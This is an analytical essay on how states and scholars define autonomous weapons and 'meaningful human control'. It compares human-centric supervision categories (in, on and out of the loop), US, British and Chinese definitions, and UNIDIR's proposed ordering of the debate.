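# Human-centric and system-centric approaches to meaningful human control of autonomous weapons

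## Autonomous weapons and the demand for meaningful human control

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and engage targets without further human action. Governments still dispute how to word the definition. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, describes weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention" and calls them "already a reality". Some have been in service for years. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) gave the example of the Harpy, a munition that loiters over a wide area and strikes without anyone approving the specific target.

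Critics of autonomous weapons object mainly to the loss of human control over the use of force. Many of them demand meaningful human control, meaning that people keep enough understanding of, influence over and responsibility for each use of force. How much is enough remains in dispute, partly because there are two ways to define an autonomous weapon system (AWS). One is by what the human does while it operates (approve each attack, supervise, or neither), and the other is by what the machine is and can do. The two definitions do not always cover the same weapons.

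### The steps of an attack

An attack on a single target has roughly six steps: detecting an object, identifying it, selecting it as a target, deciding to attack, engaging it with force and assessing the result. This is a simplification. UNIDIR's 2014 list of the processes that make up military control starts earlier, with collecting intelligence, and separates the legal calculations from the decision itself.

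The UK Ministry of Defence described such an attack in a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36, quotes the passage. An aircraft watches a given area for a particular type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. Say the target type is a tank. The aircraft's sensors sweep the area and register a warm object against cooler ground (detection). Software compares the object's heat and outline with a stored profile (identification) and, if several objects match, can rank them and put one forward (selection). The supervisor then has to judge whether an attack would be lawful and within the rules of engagement, and authorise it or call it off (decision). If the attack goes ahead, the weapon is released and guided to the target (engagement), and afterwards someone studies the images to see what it hit.

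Software can perform each of these steps in some form, although performing the fourth is not the same as making the judgment that the law requires there. Even assessment is no longer done only by people. A later UNIDIR primer, also titled *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), notes that the F-35 fighter already has a limited capability to assess battle damage. A decision-support system stops after selection and leaves a human to decide and to release the weapon, whereas an AWS continues through engagement. Moving from the first to the second may be "only a small technical step" in engineering terms, as the Ministry's note called it, but it removes the only point at which a person considers the particular target before the weapon strikes it.

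With sensor-fused munitions, people stopped choosing the individual target some time ago. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) describes how these weapons work, using the German SMArt 155 as an example. A commander sets a search area shortly before launch. Once over the area, the munition's sensors scan for objects that match set parameters, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and it homes in on the first match. The commander chooses the area and the kind of object, but the sensors and algorithm determine which vehicle is destroyed. Heat is only a proxy for the intended target, and according to the paper, a tractor, a lorry or a school bus could fit the profile.

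This is separate from how precise a weapon is. A bomb that steers itself to satellite coordinates may be extremely precise, but a person has already chosen its target. UNIDIR contrasts it with a munition that flies to an area and then searches for a class of target, such as a ship or a radar emitter. The munition's own processing then determines part of the choice of target. Better guidance improves the engagement step but does not determine whether a person or a machine decided the earlier steps.

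### What the law requires, and of whom

International humanitarian law (IHL) is the law of armed conflict. States broadly accept that it covers these weapons, and the UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms this. Three IHL duties apply directly to the steps above.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct each attack at a specific military objective. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm attackers expect would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target, to choose means and methods that spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

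A planner cannot run any of these tests just once, because the results can change. A lorry may carry ammunition in the morning and flour in the afternoon, and attacking it beside a clinic raises a different proportionality question from attacking it on an empty road. Article 36 argued against relying on fixed target profiles because an object that fits the profile may be a legitimate target at one time and place and immune from attack at another.

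The argument that these duties fall on people rests partly on the wording of the law. In a background paper for UN delegates, Article 36 (2016) observed that the article on precautions in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of the rules, refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The group takes this to mean human beings, and cites the lawyer Marco Sassòli, who told an ICRC meeting in 2014 that "only human beings are addressees of international humanitarian law". On this view, only people apply the law. A machine runs a process, such as firing at certain heat patterns, which a commander takes into account when judging whether the planned attack is lawful.

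Article 36 also objected that the Ministry of Defence's note misdescribed judgments of distinction and proportionality as problems that are "difficult for a machine to solve" and would probably need artificial intelligence. It argued that nobody can say exactly when civilian harm outweighs military advantage, that legal scholars and states weigh the factors differently, and that the law develops as people argue over such cases and answer for their actions. The group added that compliance has value only because the person complying could have done otherwise, and that no one would want to field a machine free to break the law.

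Neither argument rules out autonomous weapons by itself. The Ministry maintained in its note that an aircraft firing on the basis of its own sensors would be "entirely legal", provided someone could show that its controlling system properly assessed the legal principles. A defender of AWS can also accept that the duties belong to people and argue that the commander fulfils them before launch. Article 36 concedes that existing law does not plainly impose a very narrow limit. The dispute then depends on how much a single legal judgment may cover. The legal duties apply to "an attack", which can include several strikes on several objects. If a commander may treat a week of independent searching across a province as one attack, one judgment at the start covers everything the weapon does afterwards, and that judgment can include very little about any particular target or the civilians near it.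 Article 36 feared that autonomy would broaden the meaning of "an attack" in this way until the duties meant little, without any state formally breaching them.

### How Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" arose from a difference between two British documents. On 26 March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The 2011 doctrine note accepted that an attack with no human assessment of the target could be lawful. Article 36 compared the two in its paper *Killer Robots*. It published the paper on 23 April 2013, the day it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition seeking a ban.

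Article 36 thought the pledge excluded almost nothing. Nobody expects an AWS to operate unless a human has set some parameters of its mission, so a government can always point to some human control. The group used the word "meaningful" to set a threshold. It called for meaningful human control "over individual attacks" and gave an initial outline of what that requires: adequate information, a positive human act to start the attack, and accountability for its outcome.

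Article 36's memorandum for UN delegates that November gave an example that has remained part of the argument. A person could sit in a weapon's control loop and press a fire button every time a light came on, knowing nothing else. This person is present and causes every shot, but does not control the weapon in any useful sense. The example counts against any rule that merely requires a human somewhere in the process.

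Critics have complained from the start that "meaningful" is vague. Article 36 answered that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be equally vague until states spelled out what control they considered necessary, and that the word mainly marks where this work remains to be done. That is a fair defence of the word, but it also means that a government commits itself to little by endorsing the phrase. Speakers also soon began to leave out the part of the phrase that specified what humans should control, and UNIDIR found them variously demanding control over weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks. These demands differ because a commander can have good control of a weapon in general, in the sense of being able to recall it, and still know nothing about a particular strike.

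### Why the UN talks took it up

The main forum for discussing autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which states ban or restrict particular weapons, usually because they cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The treaty is a short framework agreement to which states attach a protocol for each type of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule.

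In November 2013, as the parties considered whether to open talks on autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch (2013) told their meeting that there should always be meaningful human control over "targeting and kill decisions". At the first meeting of experts, in May 2014, many states welcomed the concept as a useful basis for discussion, while others thought it needed more work, according to UNIDIR. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to continue the work. Despite its name, the group is open to any party to the treaty, as Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* notes, which makes it closer to a negotiating body than to a scientific panel.

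The concept suited this setting for several reasons, most of which UNIDIR identified early. Diplomats could discuss it without a technical background and without predicting how robotics and artificial intelligence would develop, at a time when much of the discussion concerned machines nobody had built. It fitted IHL, which already presupposes human judgment and assigns responsibility to people, and it left room for ethical objections that a purely legal or technical debate would have pushed aside. UNIDIR also doubted that the lack of a definition made the concept unworkable, since the law of war already relies on terms such as "unnecessary suffering", which its treaties do not define.

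The term's vagueness probably also helped it gain support. Supporters of a ban could argue that no fully autonomous weapon would meet the standard, while other governments could hold that good design and sound command procedures would meet it. UNIDIR reported that by October 2017, 19 states backed a pre-emptive ban and many more endorsed meaningful human control, "with no shared definition". The question is still unsettled in law. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the CCW's parties gave the expert group two more years to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be legally binding.

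### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States introduced its own formula in November 2012, some months before Article 36's paper appeared. According to UNIDIR, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires engineers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Here and throughout the debate, an operator is the person who activates, directs or supervises the weapon during use.

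The two phrases differ in three ways. First, control includes the means to act on a judgment, whereas a person can exercise judgment without having those means. A commander who thinks carefully before launching a weapon that nobody can recall has used judgment but gives up control at launch. UNIDIR accordingly calls judgment the "more passive" notion. Second, "appropriate" lets the required level vary with the circumstances, while Article 36 chose "meaningful" because it wanted a general principle. Third, the directive's requirement concerns how engineers design the weapon, while Article 36's demand applies separately to every attack.

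There is a practical case for the flexibility of the American wording. A crew defending a ship against incoming missiles may have no time to approve each shot, so the sensible place for human judgment is the decision to switch the system on. But the same wording could allow a much smaller human role in a crowded city, if commanders thought it appropriate. It is hard to say how much the two standards differ in practice, because neither document specifies the level its adjective requires.

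### Two questions, three families of definition

These arguments involve two questions that people often conflate: what the human is doing and what the machine is. For example, a commander using a sensor-fused munition chooses the area and the target type, then has no further part in the attack. The munition is a fairly simple device that matches heat readings against a fixed profile and learns nothing. Someone who focuses on the commander's limited role may well call the weapon autonomous, while someone who focuses on the simplicity of the device may call it merely automatic.

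In 2017, UNIDIR sorted the existing definitions of autonomous weapons into three groups. The human-centric approach defines or classifies a weapon by the human's role in its use, such as whether a person is in, on or out of the loop. The system-centric approach, which UNIDIR calls "technology-centric", defines or classifies a weapon by technical properties such as the ability to learn or adapt. The task-based approach defines a weapon by the tasks it performs without a human, especially what the ICRC calls the critical functions of selecting targets (including searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking them) and attacking them. The working definition of an AWS given at the outset is task-based.

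A system-centric approach examines the technical properties of the weapon, including its sensors and software. "System" here does not mean the wider organisation of commanders, planners, operators and machines, which engineers and sociologists also call a system. An analyst who judges human control by studying that organisation is still asking mainly what the people in it do.

UNIDIR thought the three approaches had been competing needlessly and that states should take them in order. States would first agree on the role they want people to keep, then identify the tasks whose automation threatens it, and consider the technology last.

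## Classifying weapons by how closely a human supervises them

UNIDIR wanted states to agree on the human role before they discussed technology. The three most familiar terms for that role are in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. The loop is the cycle in which a control system reads its sensors, chooses an action and carries it out. Each term describes how far a person takes part in that cycle while the weapon is in use.

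### One engagement in each category

Suppose a gun protects a military base against drones. Its radar detects a small object heading for the fence. Software uses the object's size and flight path to identify it as a hostile drone, then selects it as the next target. Up to this point, the engagement is the same in every category.

If the operator is in the loop, the gun holds fire until she authorises the shot. Her screen may show a recommendation and a countdown, but the countdown only shows how soon the drone will arrive. If she has left her desk or cannot decide, the gun does not fire and the drone gets through.

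If the supervisor is on the loop, the gun fires when the countdown ends unless she cancels, so it fires even if she has left her desk. She may see the same information on her screen as she would in the loop.

A human supervisor is out of the loop if she switched a gun on earlier and cannot stop it from firing a particular shot. The designers may have given her no override, jamming may have cut the link, or the gun may fire faster than a person can react. She is out of the loop in these cases even if she is at her desk.

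| Category | Who must act for the attack to go ahead | What happens if the operator does nothing | Who can stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The operator, before each attack | No attack | The operator, by withholding approval |
| On the loop | Nobody, once the weapon is active | The attack goes ahead | The operator, by overriding in time |
| Out of the loop | Nobody, once the weapon is active | The attack goes ahead | Nobody in time |

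The clearest test of whether a human is in or on the loop is what happens when the operator does nothing. A weapon with a human in the loop waits for approval, while one with a human on the loop attacks unless the operator stops it. This test works even though both consoles may have the same approve and reject buttons and both manufacturers may say that a human is in charge. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09, includes a design rule based on this principle for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. If an uncrewed platform carrying such a weapon loses its communications, the weapon must not select and engage new targets by itself.

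The gun fires in both the on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop cases, so the test does not separate them. They differ in whether a person could have stopped the gun in time, which is a matter of degree. An operator with ten seconds and a clear radar picture may have a fair chance to cancel, but one with a tenth of a second has none. The label "on the loop" does not indicate how often supervisors manage to intervene in practice.

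An operator in the loop may also be unable to cancel an attack she has approved. Once a homing missile has launched, for example, she may have no way to recall it. The weapon still counts as in-the-loop because the category depends only on whether the attack needed her action.

Weapons that fire by default are mainly used to defend against fast attacks. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) found that most existing weapons able to find and attack targets on their own were defensive. Crews supervised these weapons and intended them to fire unprompted only when a person would have too little time to respond. The only offensive weapons known to be able to find and attack targets on their own were loitering munitions, and people set the area, duration and category of target beforehand.

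### From undersea vehicles to weapons

The idea of classifying machines by the human's role in their decisions is older than the debate about autonomous weapons. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studied remotely operated undersea vehicles, published a scale with ten levels of automation. At the lowest level the person does the whole job, and at the highest the computer does it without consulting anyone. At level 5 the computer carries out an action if the human approves, and at level 6 it tells the human in time for them to stop the action. The boundary between human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop weapons falls between these two levels.

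Their work belongs to the study of supervisory control, which examines how people direct and monitor machines that run their own control loops. The scale was not specific to weapons, and it does not specify which level is right for a given task.

*Losing Humanity*, a November 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, brought the three categories to a wide audience. The report noted that people often divided robotic weapons this way. It defined in-the-loop weapons as those that can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. On-the-loop weapons can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons can do both with no human input or interaction.

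The organisation wanted a ban on "fully autonomous weapons". It included in that group every out-of-the-loop weapon and, although its categories did not require this, any on-the-loop weapon whose supervision was so limited that the human made practically no difference. It cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured lethal autonomous robots but thought an override would be ineffective if the operator merely rubber-stamped each engagement. This broad definition makes sense for a campaign against uncontrolled weapons, but it means the ban covers only some on-the-loop weapons, and someone has to judge the quality of their supervision to know which ones.

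### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in the same month. The directive's 2023 revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes operator-supervised weapons, which allow an operator to step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Semi-autonomous weapons are intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. They may use software to find, track and prioritise potential targets, provided the operator still decides which of them to engage.

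*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, matches "in the loop" roughly to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" most closely to the operator-supervised category.

The Dutch government's 2017 working definition, which UNIDIR reproduces, covers only weapons whose attack, once launched, "cannot be stopped by human intervention". UNIDIR pointed out that this might leave very few weapons, such as swarms or submersibles without communications. The drone gun with its operator on the loop is autonomous under the American definition, because no one has to choose the target, but not under the Dutch one, because someone can stop the attack. For Human Rights Watch, the answer depends on how much supervision the operator can really give. All three definitions are based on the human's role, but on different human abilities,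 so two governments can share the approach and still classify the same gun differently.

The Pentagon uses the classification to help decide which weapons need senior review. An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt as long as they have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously. Some operator-supervised weapons are also exempt, if they fire at equipment rather than people and defend bases, vehicles or vessels against fast or overwhelming attacks.

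The 2023 revision of the U.S. Department of Defense directive preserved the earlier definition (Human Rights Watch, 2023), and in that respect it was fair for an official quoted by the department to call it "a clarification, not a major change". However, the revision allows more supervised weapons to enter service without senior review, although they remain in the same category. In 2012, a supervised weapon could skip the review only if it defended a crewed installation or was on board the crewed platform it defended. The 2023 text adds exemptions for networked defence, in which the weapon may be some distance from the base it protects, and for the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

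Another revision may change more than that. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS wants the new text to cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drone or munition that strikes. By contrast, Gallego (2026), a US senator, worried in a letter to the defense secretary that a rapid update could shorten testing and limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline.

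### Sharkey's five levels

Three categories are coarse. *Losing control of our humanity*, from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, objects that "in the loop" could mean as little as pressing a button to start an attack, or even programming a weapon for its mission. Noel Sharkey, a specialist in artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, drew on research on supervisory control to make finer distinctions. His *Staying in the loop* (2016) replaced the contrast between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons with levels of supervisory control, which he thought would make command more transparent and responsibility easier to allocate. He had spoken on the subject at an expert meeting in March 2014, whose proceedings appear in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014).

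Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adopted his scale with slight changes. In their version it runs as follows:

1. A person selects and engages targets and initiates any attack.
2. A program suggests alternative targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects targets and a person must approve before the attack.
4. A program selects and engages targets while a person supervises and can abort the attack.
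5. A program selects and attacks targets with no further human involvement.

The operator is in the loop at levels 1, 2 and 3, because there is no attack if she does nothing. These levels differ in how much of the thinking she does. *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) defines level 1 as one where a person "deliberates about a target" before initiating any attack. At level 3 she starts from a target that the program has already picked, and Sharkey worried that people readily take the information in front of them as complete. In his example, a man firing a rifle seems to be a hostile fighter, but a quick look around shows that he is shooting at a wolf that is after his goats. The default switches from no attack to attack between levels 3 and 4, so the coarse and fine schemes agree on that boundary.

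Amoroso and Tamburrini used the levels to write rules instead of definitions. Each rule has an "if" part, which describes the mission, the place and how the weapon will perform its tasks, and a "then" part, which states the kind of control the law would require for that use. Such rules could allow level 4 for a ship's missile defences on the open sea but require level 1 in a town. This is a better use of the scale than defining where autonomy begins, because supervision that is adequate in one setting may be reckless in another.

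A higher level does not always mean less human control, because the scale measures only how work is divided between person and program. It does not account for time, information or workload. An operator who has to choose among forty suggested targets in a minute (level 2) may give each one less thought than an operator who has an hour to check a single nomination (level 3).

### Why these schemes are human-centric

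All of these schemes classify weapons by the human's role. The directive fits least neatly, because its definition also names two tasks, selecting and engaging, and so overlaps with the task-based approach. But it separates semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by whether an operator selected the target, and supervised weapons from the rest by whether an operator can intervene. CSIS describes the definition as a test "grounded in the human's role over targeting" and not in what the system is made of.

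Very different machines can therefore share a category, since a weapon's ability to learn or adapt does not affect its classification. Just Security considers the Israeli Harpy, which could already find and attack radar emitters in the early 1990s, arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. It also cites the V2U, a munition that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that reportedly uses artificial intelligence to perceive, select and engage targets without any operator. The Harpy looks for a radar signal and the V2U may interpret a complex scene, but no person chooses the particular target for either weapon.

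A weapon can also change category without any change to its hardware. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", according to Just Security, and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Used that way, it is operator-supervised. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort, which makes the drone semi-autonomous when it is used as he described. Under Pentagon policy, a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes goes to senior review as an autonomous weapon, unless an exemption applies.

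Whether a homing missile counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous can depend on where the crew fires it. A missile that locks on after launch is semi-autonomous if the crew uses it so that its seeker will probably find only the targets they have selected. The directive allows them to select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. If the crew fired the same missile into a valley in the hope that some tank of the right model was there, the use would be autonomous because nobody would have selected the target. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a swarm at a formation that reconnaissance saw twenty minutes earlier and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the swarm then hunts them one by one, it is unclear whether it is still attacking a group that a person chose.

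Because of this flexibility, inspecting a weapon may not reveal its category. The maker of the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, states that its precision strikes are carried out entirely by a human operator. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the drone's possible use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters with no data link between operator and munition, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there. The manufacturer disputes that. Both accounts concern the same drone, so an investigator could decide between them only by finding out what the operators did.

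### UNIDIR's four arguments

One of UNIDIR's four reasons for starting from the human role was that it provides a common language. This claim is convincing, since anyone can follow the example of the gun and the empty desk. *Filling the Empty Box*, from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), argues similarly that the phrase "meaningful human control" is easy to understand and lets diplomats avoid the intractable argument over where automation ends and autonomy begins.

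But governments have not agreed on one wording, let alone one meaning. The Cove, a professional site of the Australian Army, lists the official phrases: one British defence document uses "appropriate human oversight" and another uses "meaningful human control", NATO uses "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states advocated "meaningful human control" in a joint statement of September 2025. The supervision categories are more exact than these phrases because the default test fixes the meaning of at least one boundary between them.

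UNIDIR also argued that the approach focuses on states' shared aim of keeping some form of control over all weapons. Hardly anyone disputes an aim this broad. The Dutch government could see no reason why a state would want a weapon that was intrinsically beyond human control. There is much less agreement on the questions the categories raise. CSIS sees economic and moral sense in pulling soldiers back from the front and moving them "eventually onto the loop rather than in it", while Human Rights Watch would ban some of the weapons that such a move could produce.

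Governments and their suppliers, like think tanks and campaigners, can endorse "some form of control" and still disagree about what it forbids. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in early 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

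The argument that the categories fit IHL is stronger, and recent legal work supports it while showing that the fit is imperfect. Sari (2026) divides the duty to verify a target into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in legal terms, and identifying the individual person or object. He concludes that nobody can fully discharge this duty when activating the weapon, because the duty applies to the actual person or object the weapon will strike. Human involvement after launch, which the supervision categories track, is therefore legally relevant. But people and machines can divide the four elements in many ways, and the label "on the loop" does not indicate who does which, information a lawyer would need before judging an attack.

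UNIDIR also argued that the approach leaves room for ethics, including the "dictates of the public conscience". The phrase comes from the Martens Clause, a provision in the treaties on war that keeps people under the protection of humanity and conscience where no specific rule applies. Human Rights Watch relied on the clause in 2012, and added that soldiers can feel compassion and that a dictator's troops may refuse to fire on their own people. These objections are about the absence of a person, which a classification by human role captures and a list of technical properties would miss.

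The categories are less useful for assessing the opposing moral argument. UNIDIR noted that some hold that states have a responsibility to develop and deploy autonomous weapons if greater precision would reduce harm to civilians. That argument depends on outcomes, and the level of human supervision doesn't show how many civilians a weapon kills. A careless crew in the loop could harm more civilians than a well-designed weapon under light supervision. Someone who thinks only results matter will therefore see it as a mistake for the human-centric approach to start by asking how closely a human supervises the weapon.

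UNIDIR also acknowledged two practical drawbacks. Automation changes how people work with a machine, sometimes in harmful or costly ways, and a system is harder to test once the human counts as part of it. An engineer can run the same radar track through a program thousands of times and expect the same answer, but operators get tired, gain experience and differ from one another.

### Settling the human role first

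These limits help to explain why UNIDIR wanted states to start with the human-centric approach but not rely on it alone. Following UNIDIR's order, states considering the drone gun might first agree on the role they want people to keep for operational, legal and ethical reasons, for instance that a person must judge each attack wherever civilians may be present. Next, they would identify the tasks whose automation calls that role into question. These would include selecting the target but not turning the barrel towards a target that someone had already approved. Finally, they would describe the technical features to require or avoid, such as a control system that holds fire when the link to the operator fails.

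UNIDIR chose this order because human responsibilities and existing law apply regardless of the technology. The list of worrying tasks then narrows the technical discussion to features that matter for the human role.

It also urged states to separate description from regulation by first adopting a broad definition that covered every autonomous system, then identifying potentially problematic uses, and only then deciding on policy. Some governments seemed reluctant to adopt a broad definition, perhaps because it might cast doubt on the legality of weapons they already owned. The American directive suggests that this fear is unnecessary, since the Pentagon classes supervised missile defences as autonomous but exempts many of them from senior review.

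UNIDIR's questions are difficult to answer in order because the answer to the first depends partly on the technology. If a gun has to fire within a second of detecting a missile, a rule that a person must approve each shot effectively bans the gun. States that adopted the rule without knowing this might abandon it as soon as their navies objected. They would probably have to go through the questions more than once, revising the role they had set for people after learning how it would limit their weapons.

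## Defining weapons by the machine's abilities or its tasks

The supervision categories group the Harpy with the V2U, although their software is very different. A system-centric definition can separate the two because it is based on what the machine can do, such as learn, plan or understand an order.

### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Definitions usually start with three levels of machine, which from lowest to highest are automatic, automated and autonomous. In their 2017 survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin and Verbruggen describe an automatic machine as one that responds mechanically to its sensors and steps through a fixed procedure. A simple example is a landmine, whose only rule is to detonate if the weight on it falls within a set range. An automated machine can cope with some variation in its surroundings, but it still follows prewritten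 rules, so a person who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous machine chooses between courses of action to reach a goal, and people may be unable to predict its individual actions.

Real weapons are difficult to place on this ladder. Specialists disagree about whether the top two rungs differ in kind or whether an autonomous machine is just a more complex automated one. Watching a machine doesn't show which it is, because one that deals well with a surprise may be following a rule written for that case. Predictability is an uncertain guide too, because a program with ten rules is easy to predict and one with a hundred thousand may not be, although both only follow rules. Boulanin and Verbruggen conclude that the distinction can be useful in theory but is hard to measure in practice. They quote the roboticist Sebastian Thrun on a measure engineers use, which relates how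 far a robot's surroundings can vary to how long it runs between failures. This measure gives a sliding scale with no point at which automation ends and autonomy begins.

The ladder also mixes autonomy with intelligence. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, distinguish autonomy, a system's freedom in how it achieves its goals, from intelligence, its ability to work out the best course of action. Software that ranks targets very well but is only allowed to advise an officer has intelligence but little autonomy, while a crude munition allowed to roam a whole province has a lot of autonomy but little intelligence. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers and robots work together, reports that there is still no accepted benchmark for deciding objectively whether a weapon is fully autonomous.

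### The British and Chinese thresholds

The British Ministry of Defence used to reserve the term "autonomous" for machines with very advanced abilities. Its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing its own course of action to bring about a desired state. British diplomats had told the Geneva talks a year earlier that such a weapon would grasp what a commander intends to do "and perhaps more importantly why". If a commander ordered it to keep a bridge open for retreating troops, a machine that met this definition would infer, without a specific rule, that it should not blow up an enemy lorry in the middle of the bridge.

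UNIDIR found it unclear how to test whether a weapon understands why a human gave it an order. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, added that AI systems lacked this understanding and were very unlikely to gain it. That forecast looks less certain now that language models can turn a general instruction into a plan. But people still dispute whether these models understand the instruction, so understanding is no easier to test for.

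While the definition was in force, the Ministry could say that the UK "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems" and did not intend to develop them. Article 36 objected that such statements might look progressive without limiting what Britain could build. A House of Lords committee found the country out of step with its partners, whose definitions are mostly based on whether a human intervenes. The Ministry replaced the doctrine in 2022. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) describes the new text as softening the test but still narrower than the American and Red Cross definitions. The new doctrine also repeats the assurance, this time about "armed autonomous aircraft systems".

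China's definition is narrow in a different way. Its 2018 position paper, which Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce, listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons:

1. Lethality: the weapon has a large enough charge, and the means, to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
3. Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop it once it has started.
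4. Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, situation or target.
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

The second and third characteristics are about what people cannot do, so the list is partly human-centric. The fifth is the clearest system-centric element.

China (2022) proposed a rule based on these criteria. States would prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulate acceptable ones. Weapons with all five characteristics would be unacceptable, and a ban could follow the model of the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous but would always be under human control.

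Some weapons would fit neither group, such as one that nobody can control or stop but that does not learn. It lacks the fifth characteristic and fails the condition for acceptable weapons. The fourth characteristic narrows the ban further, because a weapon that strikes regardless of its target would already violate the principle of distinction. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6* describes a simpler proposal from seven European states. They would outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, whether or not the weapons learn, and regulate other lethal weapons with autonomous features.

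*China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online post that quotes research based on interviews with Chinese delegates, calls the Chinese threshold "extremely high". The delegates did not accept that it was narrow, because they thought weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. This reasonably answers the charge that the definition describes science fiction, but it does not explain why the definition also requires a weapon to learn and strike indiscriminately. In 2011, China's armed forces had used a much wider definition, which covered weapons that use AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically.

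### Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, clause by clause

Taddeo and Blanchard wanted a definition that served no government's political aims. They compared twelve official definitions from 2012 to 2020 and found that the most common features were autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and purpose of use. Only the French and Chinese definitions mentioned learning. They considered its absence from the others a serious omission because armed forces increasingly build weapons that rely on AI.

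They begin their definition by calling the weapon an "artificial agent". In computer science, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, so the term includes very simple machines.

Under the next clause, an autonomous agent must at minimum be able to change its own internal states to achieve a goal in a changing environment, without the direct intervention of another agent. An internal state is the way the system is configured at a given moment. For example, a loitering munition might search for one kind of radar and, if it finds none, search for a second kind. Each search is a separate internal state, and the munition moves between them by itself. A landmine does not meet this minimum because it pursues no goal and only reacts to a trigger.

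The agent "may also" have some ability to change its own transition rules, which determine when it moves from one state to another. For example, the munition might have a rule to give up on the first radar after thirty minutes. If it detected that local radars often stayed silent for longer and extended the wait by itself, it would be changing that rule. Taddeo and Blanchard call this adapting. The ability is optional, and they write that both rule-based and learning systems can count as autonomous.

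The definition also requires that someone deploy the weapon to exert kinetic force (physical force, such as from a bullet or a blast) against a person or an object. To do this, the weapon must be able to "identify, select or attack" the target without another agent's intervention. Because this last requirement lists tasks, the definition is not purely system-centric.

The definition covers AWS that people operate with a human in, on or out of the loop, so whether a weapon counts as an AWS does not depend on human control. Taddeo and Blanchard argue that autonomy makes human intervention unnecessary but still allows human control. Under the definition, lethal AWS are the subset whose goal is to use force against human beings.

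### The case for describing the machine

Arms treaties usually describe the weapon itself. UNIDIR notes that the CCW has traditionally dealt with classes of weapons through features such as technical specifications, range, payload and intended operating environment. An inspector can measure a payload and could, at least in principle, check whether a weapon's software continues to learn after deployment, but cannot determine a Kargu-2's supervision category by inspecting it.

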